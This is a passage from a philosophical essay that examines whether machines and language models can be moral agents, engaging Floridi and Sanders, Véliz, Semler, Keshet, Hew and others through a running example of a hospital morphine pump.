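Powers calls a reason "an abstraction outside of the material realm", but it is hard to see how an abstraction could cause a robot's arm to move. Davidson avoided this problem by saying that the reason and the brain event are a single event under two descriptions. Powers could say the same about computers and still keep the point that matters to him, that the physical description does not reveal the reason.

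He is less convincing on what makes a state the machine's own. He says he can think of no evidence that could show that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, but a lack of evidence against a claim is not evidence for it. Anyone who reads that the computer represents Jones as standing at certain coordinates will naturally take this state to be about Jones. Searle's objection is that the computer may contain only a pattern that we take to be about Jones.

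Powers also denies that a moral agent has to be conscious. He points out that a book's sentences are about things although the book is not conscious, so having intentional contents does not require consciousness. This is true, but the book's intentionality is derived, so the example does not show that something without consciousness could have intentional states of its own, which Powers requires of a moral agent.

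### Other minds

In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) takes Powers's point about evidence further, dropping the requirement that moral agents have mental states and looking for observable criteria instead. We cannot see other people's intentions, so we judge them by what they say and do. He argues that if we had to verify something's mental states before calling it a moral agent, we could not apply the term to other human beings, whom any acceptable account must include. He returns to the argument in *Do others mind?* (2021), adding that a machine may one day be responsible for something when no human being is, whether or not anyone can punish it.

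This has the same weakness as Floridi's argument about privileged access, since Johnson requires a moral agent to have mental states but doesn't require anyone to have verified them. People also have evidence besides behaviour when they judge each other's mental states. I know that my own wincing goes with pain, and other people have bodies, brains and childhoods much like mine. I have less reason to infer mental states from a machine's behaviour, because the machine may produce it in a very different way, but the behaviour should still count as some evidence.

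Tollon calls his view functionalist, but it differs from functionalism about the mind, on which a machine with the right organisation would have beliefs and intentions. Tollon says that a moral agent need not have them. Following Floridi and Sanders, he adopts a level of abstraction limited to what a video camera might record in thirty seconds. Such a recording might not be enough to tell the murderous nurse from the mistaken one, or Block's machine from a person, so anyone who wants to keep the standard account has to look for more than this.

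### Must a moral agent feel anything?

A computer could perhaps have states with the right causal roles and still have no experiences. Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to burn your hand. Some think that only phenomenally conscious beings can be moral agents.

Himma's two conditions for moral agency are free choice and a grasp of moral rules. He acknowledges that neither mentions consciousness, but he thinks both presuppose it, because a moral agent is accountable, and praise or punishment makes sense only for a being that can feel pride or shame.

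This depends partly on what blame is for. If we blame wrongdoers to make them feel ashamed, there is no point in blaming something that can't feel shame. But people also blame the dead. If the murderous nurse died before anyone discovered what she had done, it would still be fitting to blame her, though she could no longer feel ashamed. Himma could say that blame is fitting because she could feel shame when she acted. He would then need another reason why that ability matters, since blaming her can no longer make her ashamed.

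In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines a "moral zombie" that behaves exactly as a human moral agent does. It gives to charity, breaks promises and apologises, but feels no guilt, sympathy or pain. Véliz argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that the same is true of algorithms, which resemble us far less.

Véliz considers eight meanings that philosophers have given to "autonomy" and finds that only two matter here, governing oneself and responding to reasons. A robot might offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but she argues that it is following an instruction and that the stranger's struggle is not a reason for it, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. A moral zombie would also step off your foot if you told it that it was hurting you, but she doubts that it would be responding to the reason you gave.

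Véliz thinks a machine that feels nothing cannot be responsible either. To be answerable to other people, an agent has to recognise their claims on it, and she thinks this takes some sense of what it is like to suffer harm. The agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But for a machine that feels nothing, she writes, values would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their weight.

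Some of Véliz's evidence concerns the algorithms of the time. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons, and that a program that finds vulnerable customers for worthless colleges can't resign in protest. Language models now often change their answers when a user gives them an argument, and they refuse some requests and give moral reasons for refusing. Véliz could say that they aren't really responding to reasons. But a moral zombie would also change its mind and resign, so her case has to rest on machines' lack of feeling.

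### A robot without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that wants to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no way to make it conscious. She argues that the team could succeed in principle, because moral agency requires four capacities and none of them needs phenomenal consciousness. The robot would still have beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler finds it difficult to see how something without any beliefs could have moral obligations, so her position is much closer to the standard account than to Floridi and Sanders's mindless morality.

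Semler argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions involved in action need not be felt. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she relies on this when she packs her passport for a trip to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. An intention to raise your arm has no feeling of its own either, though your arm may feel heavy. Semler adds that the most popular theories of belief, including functionalism, do not mention feeling.

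These examples show that a conscious person can have mental states she does not feel, but not that a being that never feels anything could have them. Kaitlyn can call her belief about Switzerland to mind, and Searle later argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could become conscious. Semler needs functionalism, or something like it, to reject Searle's requirement.

The second capacity is having moral concepts. Toddlers act, but Semler thinks they are not moral agents because they lack concepts such as wrongness. She thinks having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately. This may be quite demanding, since someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

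Semler discusses Rodogno's objection that moral concepts depend on emotions. Rodogno compares a machine with a blind person who has a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw many of the right conclusions about colours, but he thinks she can't grasp how they are connected with moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue makes people feel calm, and even why it does. She would still lack part of the concept, but the part she has may be enough for a particular purpose. A robot that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects people. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

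The third capacity, responding to moral reasons, has three parts. Suppose Aleks could get home sooner by a route on which he would injure a bystander. He has to notice that he would injure someone, treat that as a reason against going that way, and change his route because of it. Semler thinks a robot could do all of this. If it believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right and therefore helped, it would be acting for a moral reason.

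Véliz says that an agent has to feel the pull of a reason. Semler answers that people sometimes work out what to do without feeling any pull, or against a strong pull the other way. If we learned that someone had made a series of good decisions without any feelings influencing them, we would not conclude that she had failed to respond to reasons. This is a strong reply if the robot really wants to do what is right, but Véliz would deny that it has a real desire. Their disagreement about reasons is therefore largely about whether a state can be a desire because of what it does.

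The fourth capacity is moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and reach conclusions about similar cases. Semler argues that these abilities involve reasoning, not feeling. A person can understand why it matters that somebody is a refugee without having been one. We also understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

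All the people in these examples have felt something, and Véliz thinks that we can understand the rest because we have experienced some pleasure and pain. Semler doubts that we understand others by extending our own feelings. Mel has been sad, but she doesn't necessarily understand what a person with depression is going through. But this may only show that some experience is not enough. It could still be necessary, just as knowing English is necessary but not enough for understanding an English contract.

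Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She also expects not to convince people who base responsibility on emotions. She claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof, so that her opponents have to explain why only feeling provides the understanding that a moral agent needs. She does not claim that any existing machine is a moral agent.

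If she and Powers are right, something could be a moral agent even though nobody could wrong it. A machine, for example, might have duties to its users even though nothing they did could hurt it.

### Language models and the argument from sampling

Keshet applies the case against machines to language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. His argument runs as follows:

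1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

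Keshet's title refers to the way these models produce text. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. The software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the model answers "yes" in about seven runs out of ten. Keshet says this is no more a choice than any other random process, and he is surely right. But his opponents can agree. An engineer can remove the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable word, and if a language model has beliefs and intentions, they must help determine the probabilities.

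The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. One reason Keshet gives for it is that developers train these models to predict text, not to understand it or say what is true. Some models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but he does not think this helps, because they produce each step in the same way. Another reason is that a model that learns only from text connects words with other words, not with the things they stand for. He says that models that also process images rely too heavily on text to escape this problem. He adds that a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

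We can't rule out that models have beliefs by citing what their training rewards, although this doesn't show that they do have them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that having beliefs might be a good way to predict text. For example, a model that kept track of where the nurse in a story had left her keys could better predict what she would do when she reached a locked cupboard. Natural selection did not directly reward true beliefs either, yet animals that could tell where the predators were had more offspring. Keshet's description of training also leaves out a stage that many current models go through after learning to predict text, in which developers have them generate answers and reinforce those that score well.

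*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's answers are consistent enough to fit a single set of beliefs, which could then be used to predict its other answers. Early models' answers often were not, but highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. For Dennett, this would be strong evidence that they have beliefs. The paper is more cautious, and accepts that a sceptic could agree with all its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Keshet takes this sceptical view, regarding the intentional stance as a way of predicting behaviour, which cannot show that a belief means anything to the system that supposedly has it.

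*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes the broadest recent argument on the other side. It concerns language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of, for example, what they have observed and what they plan to do. The paper goes through several theories of belief and argues that most of them allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Jerry Fodor, for instance, held that to believe something is to have a sentence in a "language of thought" that plays the right role in the mind. Language agents store such sentences in English. Other theories say that to believe something is to be disposed to behave and think in certain ways, and language agents can have the relevant dispositions. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which takes the roles of mental states from scientific psychology. Its supporters may deny that language agents have beliefs and desires because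 the programs' internal workings are so different from ours.

A sceptic therefore has to reject several theories of belief. But English sentences are a standard example of derived intentionality. If a nurse writes "antibiotic at midnight" in her diary, the diary does not intend anything. Unlike the diary, a language agent's note can cause the program to order the antibiotic without a person reading it. Searle would ask whether anything in the program understands the note, or whether the program only matches one string of symbols to another.

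### Evidence from inside the models

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) investigates whether a model's internal activity contains information about what users mean, as opposed to the words they use. For example, a person who writes "It's cold in here" may be making a remark or asking someone to close the window.

In the experiment, the researchers gave 120 messages to a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and recorded its internal activity just before it would have begun to reply. They trained a probe, a simple statistical program, to predict the intent behind each message from that activity. The messages came in eight pairs of phrasings. The researchers trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth, so that it could not succeed by recognising words it had seen before.

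A program that used only the words scored 0.48 on the new phrasings, no better than guessing. At one of the model's earlier layers, the probe scored 0.74, against 0.56 for a baseline with shuffled labels. The probe scored even higher at deeper layers. The paper also reports that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not cause this result.

A functionalist can say that the model has internal states that vary with what people mean, even when the wording is unfamiliar. A belief about someone's intention would do this, but it would also influence behaviour, and a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. According to the paper's subtitle, models represent intent "more reliably than they act on it", so the evidence for an influence on behaviour is weaker.

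Keshet could compare the model with his thermometer. People can read the temperature from a thermometer because its state varies with the temperature, but the thermometer has no beliefs about it. In the experiment, researchers chose the labels and built the probe, so he could say that they supplied the meaning. The functionalist would answer that a language model uses its internal states in far more varied ways than a thermometer does. We cannot learn from the results how varied those uses must be for the states to count as beliefs.

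The experiment also concerns the user's intention, not any intention of the model's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction in discussing the philosopher Grindrod, who argues that a model's words are about things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The review replies that even if Grindrod is right, this doesn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The model could have this linguistic kind of intentionality without intending anything.

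*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to examining a model's own intentions. In one example, researchers inserted an unrelated word into a reply by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, as if the model had written it. When they asked about the word, the model answered that it had not meant to write it. When they repeated the test after adding a pattern associated with a related idea to the model's internal activity, the model answered that it had meant to write the word.

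This seems to count against Keshet's claim that language models cannot treat an output as their own or disown it. The model's answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state, not only on the text in front of it. If an intention is a state that guides our actions and lets us recognise them afterwards as what we meant to do, the model has a state that fills a small part of that role. The model did claim a word that the researchers had inserted, but people can also be wrong about whether they meant to do something, so this mistake does not prove that the model has no intentions. Still, the example doesn't show that the model had planned to write the word, or that it would have kept trying if something had got in the way.

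### What functionalism would mean for reduction

If functionalism is true and an advanced ward computer has states with the right roles, then it has beliefs and intentions. On the standard account it could then be a moral agent, unless Himma and Véliz are right that it would also need to feel. An engineer could describe everything the computer did as a series of states and transitions, but it would not follow that "moral agent" means a system that can be described in that way.

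If functionalism is right, neurons, silicon chips and perhaps other things can all play the role of a belief, so describing any one of them doesn't explain what a belief is. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock have almost no parts in common, but both are clocks because they keep time. Powers draws a similar conclusion about reasons. He thinks that explaining someone's conduct morally is a different task from explaining colour blindness, and that the second explanation doesn't replace the first.

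A functionalist could still try a more abstract reduction, defining belief, desire and intention together using only inputs, outputs and the ways internal states affect one another. If this succeeded, it would give a technical definition of the mental states that the standard account requires. The definition would have to be far more complicated than Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, and the matchbox machine MENACE would presumably not satisfy it. Davidson would doubt that anyone could write it, but a machine, like a person, could have beliefs even if nobody ever defined belief this way.

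Two such computers might each give a patient a fatal dose of morphine. The first has read a false label and is trying to relieve pain. The second knows what is in the vial and intends to kill. If functionalism is true, we can say that the first made a mistake and the second committed murder, in the same sense that we say it of the two nurses.

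## Is a technical concept of moral agency useful even if it is not the ordinary one?

Floridi and Sanders's definition is easiest to defend as a proposal to replace the ordinary concept of a moral agent with a more useful one. Such a proposal can depart from ordinary usage without being wrong, so a critic has to show that the new concept serves its purpose poorly or that another would serve it better.

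Rudolf Carnap explained how to judge a replacement of this kind in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One of his examples is the word "fish", which people once applied to more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, roughly that of a cold-blooded animal with a backbone and gills. They had not discovered that earlier speakers were misusing their own word. They preferred the new concept because they could say much more about everything it covered. Carnap set four tests:

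1. **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
2. **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern the new concept and connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. **Fruitfulness.** The new concept helps people to state many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, to prove theorems.
4. **Simplicity.** The new concept is as simple as the other three tests allow.

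In a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's philosophy, P. F. Strawson objected that this method cannot solve a philosophical problem about an ordinary concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Even an excellent textbook would be about a different subject from the one he had in mind.

Suppose the brother of the woman who died of the morphine overdose asks whether anyone wronged her, and the hospital replies that the pump was a moral agent under the hospital's definition. He now knows how the hospital uses the term, but he still doesn't know whether anyone wronged her.

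Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, handy for a hundred purposes. A biologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a special cutting machine instead, and nobody accuses her of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocket knife. This is a good reply when the new tool has a job of its own, so Strawson's objection fails if Floridi and Sanders have a different task that calls for a sharper concept. It succeeds if they claim to have settled whether machines can do wrong in the brother's sense.

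### Accountability without responsibility

The technical concept is meant to identify the source of a good or evil without deciding whether anyone deserves praise or blame for it. Floridi calls such a source "accountable" and uses "responsible" only for agents that also had the right intentional states.

He developed the distinction to answer the only objection he thinks is strong, that machines cannot be responsible for anything. He agrees, and thinks it would be ridiculous to blame a program. His opponent concludes that a program is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be something we could in principle put on trial.

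Floridi replies that his opponent reduces all moral evaluation to questions of responsibility, which he calls a "juridical fallacy". He argues that parents tell small children they have behaved well or badly long before the children are responsible for what they do, and that a search-and-rescue dog can be the source of something good without being responsible for it. In his view, Oedipus is not responsible for killing his father, because he did his best to avoid it, but he is still the one who did it. Floridi defines the tragic as this tension between being accountable for an evil and not being responsible for it.

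These examples show that the distinction is real and that people already use it. The mistaken nurse is in much the same position as Oedipus. The nurse may feel he has to write to the patient's family, though he knows he was not at fault. Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret", and people normally have it only about things they did themselves. The driver who delivered the vial to the hospital also helped to cause the death, but we would be surprised if he felt the same way.

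However, the nurse differs from the driver because he gave the injection, which is an intentional action. Oedipus and the dogs also have minds, and a parent who tells a toddler that pushing is unkind hopes she will understand. In all these cases, being accountable means more than being a cause, but the difference seems to come from the mind of whoever is held accountable. Because Floridi leaves out the mind, he needs something else to explain this difference.

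### What separates a pump from a river in flood?

In *Moral agency without responsibility?* (2020), Fritz, Brandt and colleagues object that the idea of non-human things as sources of evil is not new. Avalanches, chainsaws, rabid dogs and falling roof tiles all cause suffering, but nobody calls an avalanche "moral".

Floridi could answer that avalanches and roof tiles are not agents, because they are not interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It is less clear that these criteria exclude a river.

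Suppose the people of a village record the local rainfall and the height of their river. The river is interactive, since it takes in rain and sometimes floods their houses. It also rises on dry days, when snow melts in mountains they cannot see, so at their level of abstraction it changes state without any input. For years, 50 millimetres of rain in a day was enough to cause a flood. Then a large flood cut a deeper channel, and now it takes 80 millimetres. As far as the villagers can tell, the river's past interactions have changed the rule by which it responds to rain. The river therefore meets all three criteria, and since it can drown people, it is a moral agent by the technical definition.

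A surveyor who measured the channel would disagree and say that only the river's state had changed, not its rule. But Floridi says the same about the matchbox machine MENACE when somebody opens the boxes, and he still thinks it right to treat software as an agent when its users cannot read the code. The villagers are in the same position as those users, because they cannot see the riverbed.

Floridi says that when we re-engineer a program so that it stops causing evil, we are not punishing it, any more than we punish a river by building higher banks. He means that we can deal with a source of evil without blaming it. But the comparison also suggests that calling the program accountable adds little to saying that it caused the harm.

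He could improve the concept by requiring an agent to adapt to whether its results were good or bad. A mail filter blocks fewer genuine messages after its user marks its mistakes, and a pump might lower its doses after patients stop breathing properly. The river cut a deeper channel, but not because the flood was bad. Then "accountable" would mean something like "a cause of good or evil that people can correct by feedback". That is more than causation, and it fits toddlers and dogs as well as filters, but it is still very different from what the dead woman's brother was asking about.

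### The concept on Carnap's tests

Floridi and Sanders's concept does rather badly on similarity. It includes the adults whom everyone already counted as moral agents, but it also includes babies, because a baby interacts with people, moves without prompting, learns, and can cause pain or delight. It even includes wasps, which learn where to find food and can kill a person with an allergy. The zoologists' concept of a fish excluded some animals that people had called fish, whereas this definition adds far more moral agents than the ordinary concept had. Carnap's test allows large differences, so this does not rule the concept out. But most of what people do with the ordinary concept, such as asking for reasons and accepting excuses, makes no sense when applied to the added agents.

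The concept does better on exactness, at least in principle. Two people who agree on the observables should usually agree on whether something is an agent. But Hew's *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014) finds the criteria "difficult to work with, and to apply reliably", and the river example suggests why. The definition also relies on the phrase "moral good or evil" without making it any more exact. Two people could agree on everything a mail filter did and still disagree about whether hiding a charity's appeal was evil.

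The technical concept is fairly simple. Its criteria take three sentences to state, though choosing a level of abstraction can take much longer.

Most of the case for the concept depends on its fruitfulness. It supports at least one useful generalisation, which is that earlier tests of anything that meets the three criteria may no longer hold, because it can change its own rules. If an inspector tests an ordinary pump in January, the result should still hold in June unless a part has worn out. But she needs to retest a pump that has revised its own dosing rules since January. The same goes for a guide dog, a nurse or a company. However, this generalisation follows from adaptability alone. It is equally true of a program that learns to sort holiday photographs, so the inspector could talk about "adaptive systems" without mentioning morality.

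Floridi is more interested in practical uses, such as a system of sanctions. Societies censure people mildly to change their behaviour, isolate them, or in extreme cases execute them. For software, he proposes monitoring and repair, disconnection from the network, and deletion without a backup. He points out that antivirus programs already offer a similar choice, since they can report an infected file, repair it, quarantine it or delete it. He also suggests that we may need organisations to police artificial agents, as we have police and courts for people. A professional code could come with a list of approved programs, and somebody would remove any program that broke the code.

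These are sensible measures, but Fritz and colleagues argue that people can take them without calling a program a moral agent. One of their examples is an Amazon program for rating job applicants. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon tried to correct the program, could not be sure it had removed the discrimination, and shut it down. The company tried to repair a source of evil and then withdrew it, as Floridi recommends, but did not need his concept of moral agency to do so.

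Floridi ends his account by arguing that it has several advantages, in reply to the objection that it may bring no real advantage even if he is right. In his view, it lets us discuss non-human sources of good and evil without treating them as if they were people. It also makes us less tempted to insist that some human being must be responsible, and lets us stop searching for a culprit when there isn't one. We can still promote good conduct where nobody is responsible, and developers are freed from what he considers the limits of the standard view.

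The point about culprits is the most persuasive. A hospital that assumes somebody must be to blame for every death may dismiss the nurse who happened to be on duty. If its managers are used to the idea that a pump can be the source of a harm, they may treat her more fairly. However, they could get the same benefit from the ordinary words "the pump caused it, and nobody was at fault". Floridi does not say which limits developers would be freed from, and some may be worth keeping.

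The new concept is only weakly fruitful, because people can do nearly everything Floridi wants with concepts they already have. Fritz and colleagues go further and call "moral agent" an empty concept once it is separated from responsibility. This exaggerates, because the definition does distinguish a pump that learns from one that doesn't. Their other complaint, that the label is redundant, is closer to the truth.

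### Does responsibility stay with people?

Even a redundant label can do harm if it changes whom people blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Matthias argues that there is a growing "responsibility gap" because, as computers become more complex and people have less control over them, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the computers do. Somebody who believes in this gap may welcome a concept that lets us name the machine as the source without going on to ask which person is responsible.

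Fritz and colleagues think this is the danger. They list eight candidates for responsibility when a system such as Amazon's harms someone: the system, its users, the managers who chose it, the organisation, the data scientists, the people whose past decisions trained it, the software engineers, and the developers of the general-purpose algorithm behind it. Floridi's concept picks out the system, the only candidate that cannot be responsible. The other seven then have an incentive to stop the inquiry there.

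Floridi writes that his view makes it more important to understand the responsibility of people who create artificial agents, and he describes his ethics as one of stewardship. But a pump manufacturer's lawyers could use his vocabulary to excuse the manufacturer, even though he does not intend that.

Hew tries to show that there is no gap. He counts something as a moral agent only if it can deserve praise or blame. He starts with the example of a mousetrap, which follows the rule "if the pressure on the trigger is high enough, close". People supplied that rule, so they bear all the responsibility for what the trap does.

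For a more complicated machine, Hew asks where its rules came from. If another program supplied them, he asks where that program's rules came from, and so on. If every chain leads after a finite number of steps to a human outside the system, the machine is not a moral agent. By this test, the pump that learns is not a moral agent. Its experience with patients has changed its dosing rules, but a learning program made the changes, and a programmer wrote that program, which has not changed.

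A machine could meet Hew's criterion only if it rewrote its own rules, including the rules for rewriting them, so thoroughly that the chain of rule-making looped back on itself and never reached a person. In 2014 Hew thought that no foreseeable technology could do this. He saw some promise in neural networks, but not in those whose connections people had fixed by training them. Developers now use AI models to help train other models, which makes the chain longer, but under his criterion this makes no difference as long as people set up the process.

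But a nurse's rules also came from elsewhere, including her parents, her teachers and her genes. Hew responds by counting an adult in her right mind as one of the suppliers of her own rules. Most people would agree, but her brain may also have a fixed way of learning, and Hew does not explain what she does that the learning pump does not.

Hew also moves too quickly from the claim that machines have no responsibility to the claim that people "retain full responsibility", because there may be cases where nobody is responsible. He argues that a person who chooses to run an unpredictable machine takes on responsibility for whatever it does, which is reasonable if she was reckless. But suppose that in ten years of trials, pumps that learn had killed far fewer patients than nurses did, and a hospital bought one for that reason. If the pump then kills a patient in a way that nobody could have foreseen,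 nobody may be to blame, just as with an unknown side effect of a well-tested drug.

Floridi could accept most of Hew's argument, since he also holds that machines are not responsible. They disagree about whether "moral agent" is a good name for something that is not responsible.

### Keeping the word for people

Several philosophers would rather reserve the term "moral agent" for people and use other terms for what machines contribute. Johnson calls computers "moral entities". She rejects the choice between treating them as moral agents and treating them as morally neutral, like rocks. Once in use, an artefact behaves as it must, just as a rock does, but somebody made it for a purpose and could have made it differently.

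Johnson illustrates the difference with a landmine that kills a child. She describes the mine's intentionality as narrow and indiscriminate, because anything heavy enough will set it off. When it explodes, the designer's, the mine's and the user's intentionality are all at work, and she thinks we can evaluate any of the three. We can ask why the soldiers mined a field where children might play, and also why the designer did not make a mine that becomes harmless after a few months.

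We can use this vocabulary to criticise a machine for how it is, not only for its effects, while still paying attention to the people behind it. Johnson hopes this attention to designers will lead to better designs.

Her vocabulary is less helpful for dividing responsibility, because she says that the designer, artefact and user "acted as one". It also puts the learning pump in the same category as the landmine. Fritz and colleagues note that in later work she separates the causal agency of things from the intentional agency of people, and adds a "triadic agency" for what they do together. Only people are responsible on this account. Fritz and colleagues think it is almost right, but find it misleading to call all three "agency".

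Brey avoids the term "moral agent" for machines and uses "moral factor" instead, which covers anything that helps to determine a morally important outcome or influences how people behave. A factor can be positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and it can be intentional or accidental. For the principle of safe driving, a speed bump is a positive intentional factor, and a pothole that happens to slow cars down is a positive accidental one. Oil that somebody spills on the road is a negative factor, and it is intentional if they meant to cause crashes.

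This is useful when many things contribute to a result. A hospital investigating the morphine death could list the pump's software, the nurse's workload, two vials that look alike and a faulty alarm, then ask which would be best to change. Heavy rain that delayed the doctor could also go on the list, although Johnson would not count it as a moral entity because nobody made it. Brey calls this kind of inquiry "structural ethics". He wants it to supplement the study of individual conduct, in which we try to persuade people rather than redesign them.

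The drawback is that very different things are grouped together. If nobody intended the learning pump to give the fatal dose, the pump is an accidental negative factor, just like the rain. Floridi's concept separates the pump from the rain more clearly, at least if he can exclude rivers. Brey suggests the further term "quasi-moral agent" for machines that can weigh moral considerations and explain their decisions. A language model that gives moral reasons for refusing a request is a better candidate for this term than the pump.

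Brey considers whether we could widen "moral agent" and still mention deliberation and responsibility whenever the agent is human. He thinks this isn't enough, because features that are no longer part of a concept come to mind less easily, and people will gradually pay them less attention. He offers no evidence for this psychological claim, and people who called whales fish did not forget that whales breathe air. But his worry is more plausible where somebody would benefit if people forgot, as the pump's manufacturer might.

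In 2020, Behdadi and Munthe proposed setting aside the question of what counts as a moral agent and asking instead what part machines should play in human practices. This avoids having to choose a word. For example, a hospital has to decide whether a pump may raise a dose without a nurse's approval, whether it may refuse a dose that a doctor has ordered, and who has to explain a death to the family. It might let the pump refuse a dose but not raise one. The hospital cannot settle these questions by calling the pump a moral agent, a moral entity or a moral factor.

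Behdadi and Munthe's approach works well for the question about doses, which the staff could settle by comparing how many patients die under each arrangement. The question about the family is different because, if the hospital wants them to receive a sincere apology, it has to know whether a machine could be sorry. That is part of the argument Behdadi and Munthe hoped to set aside.
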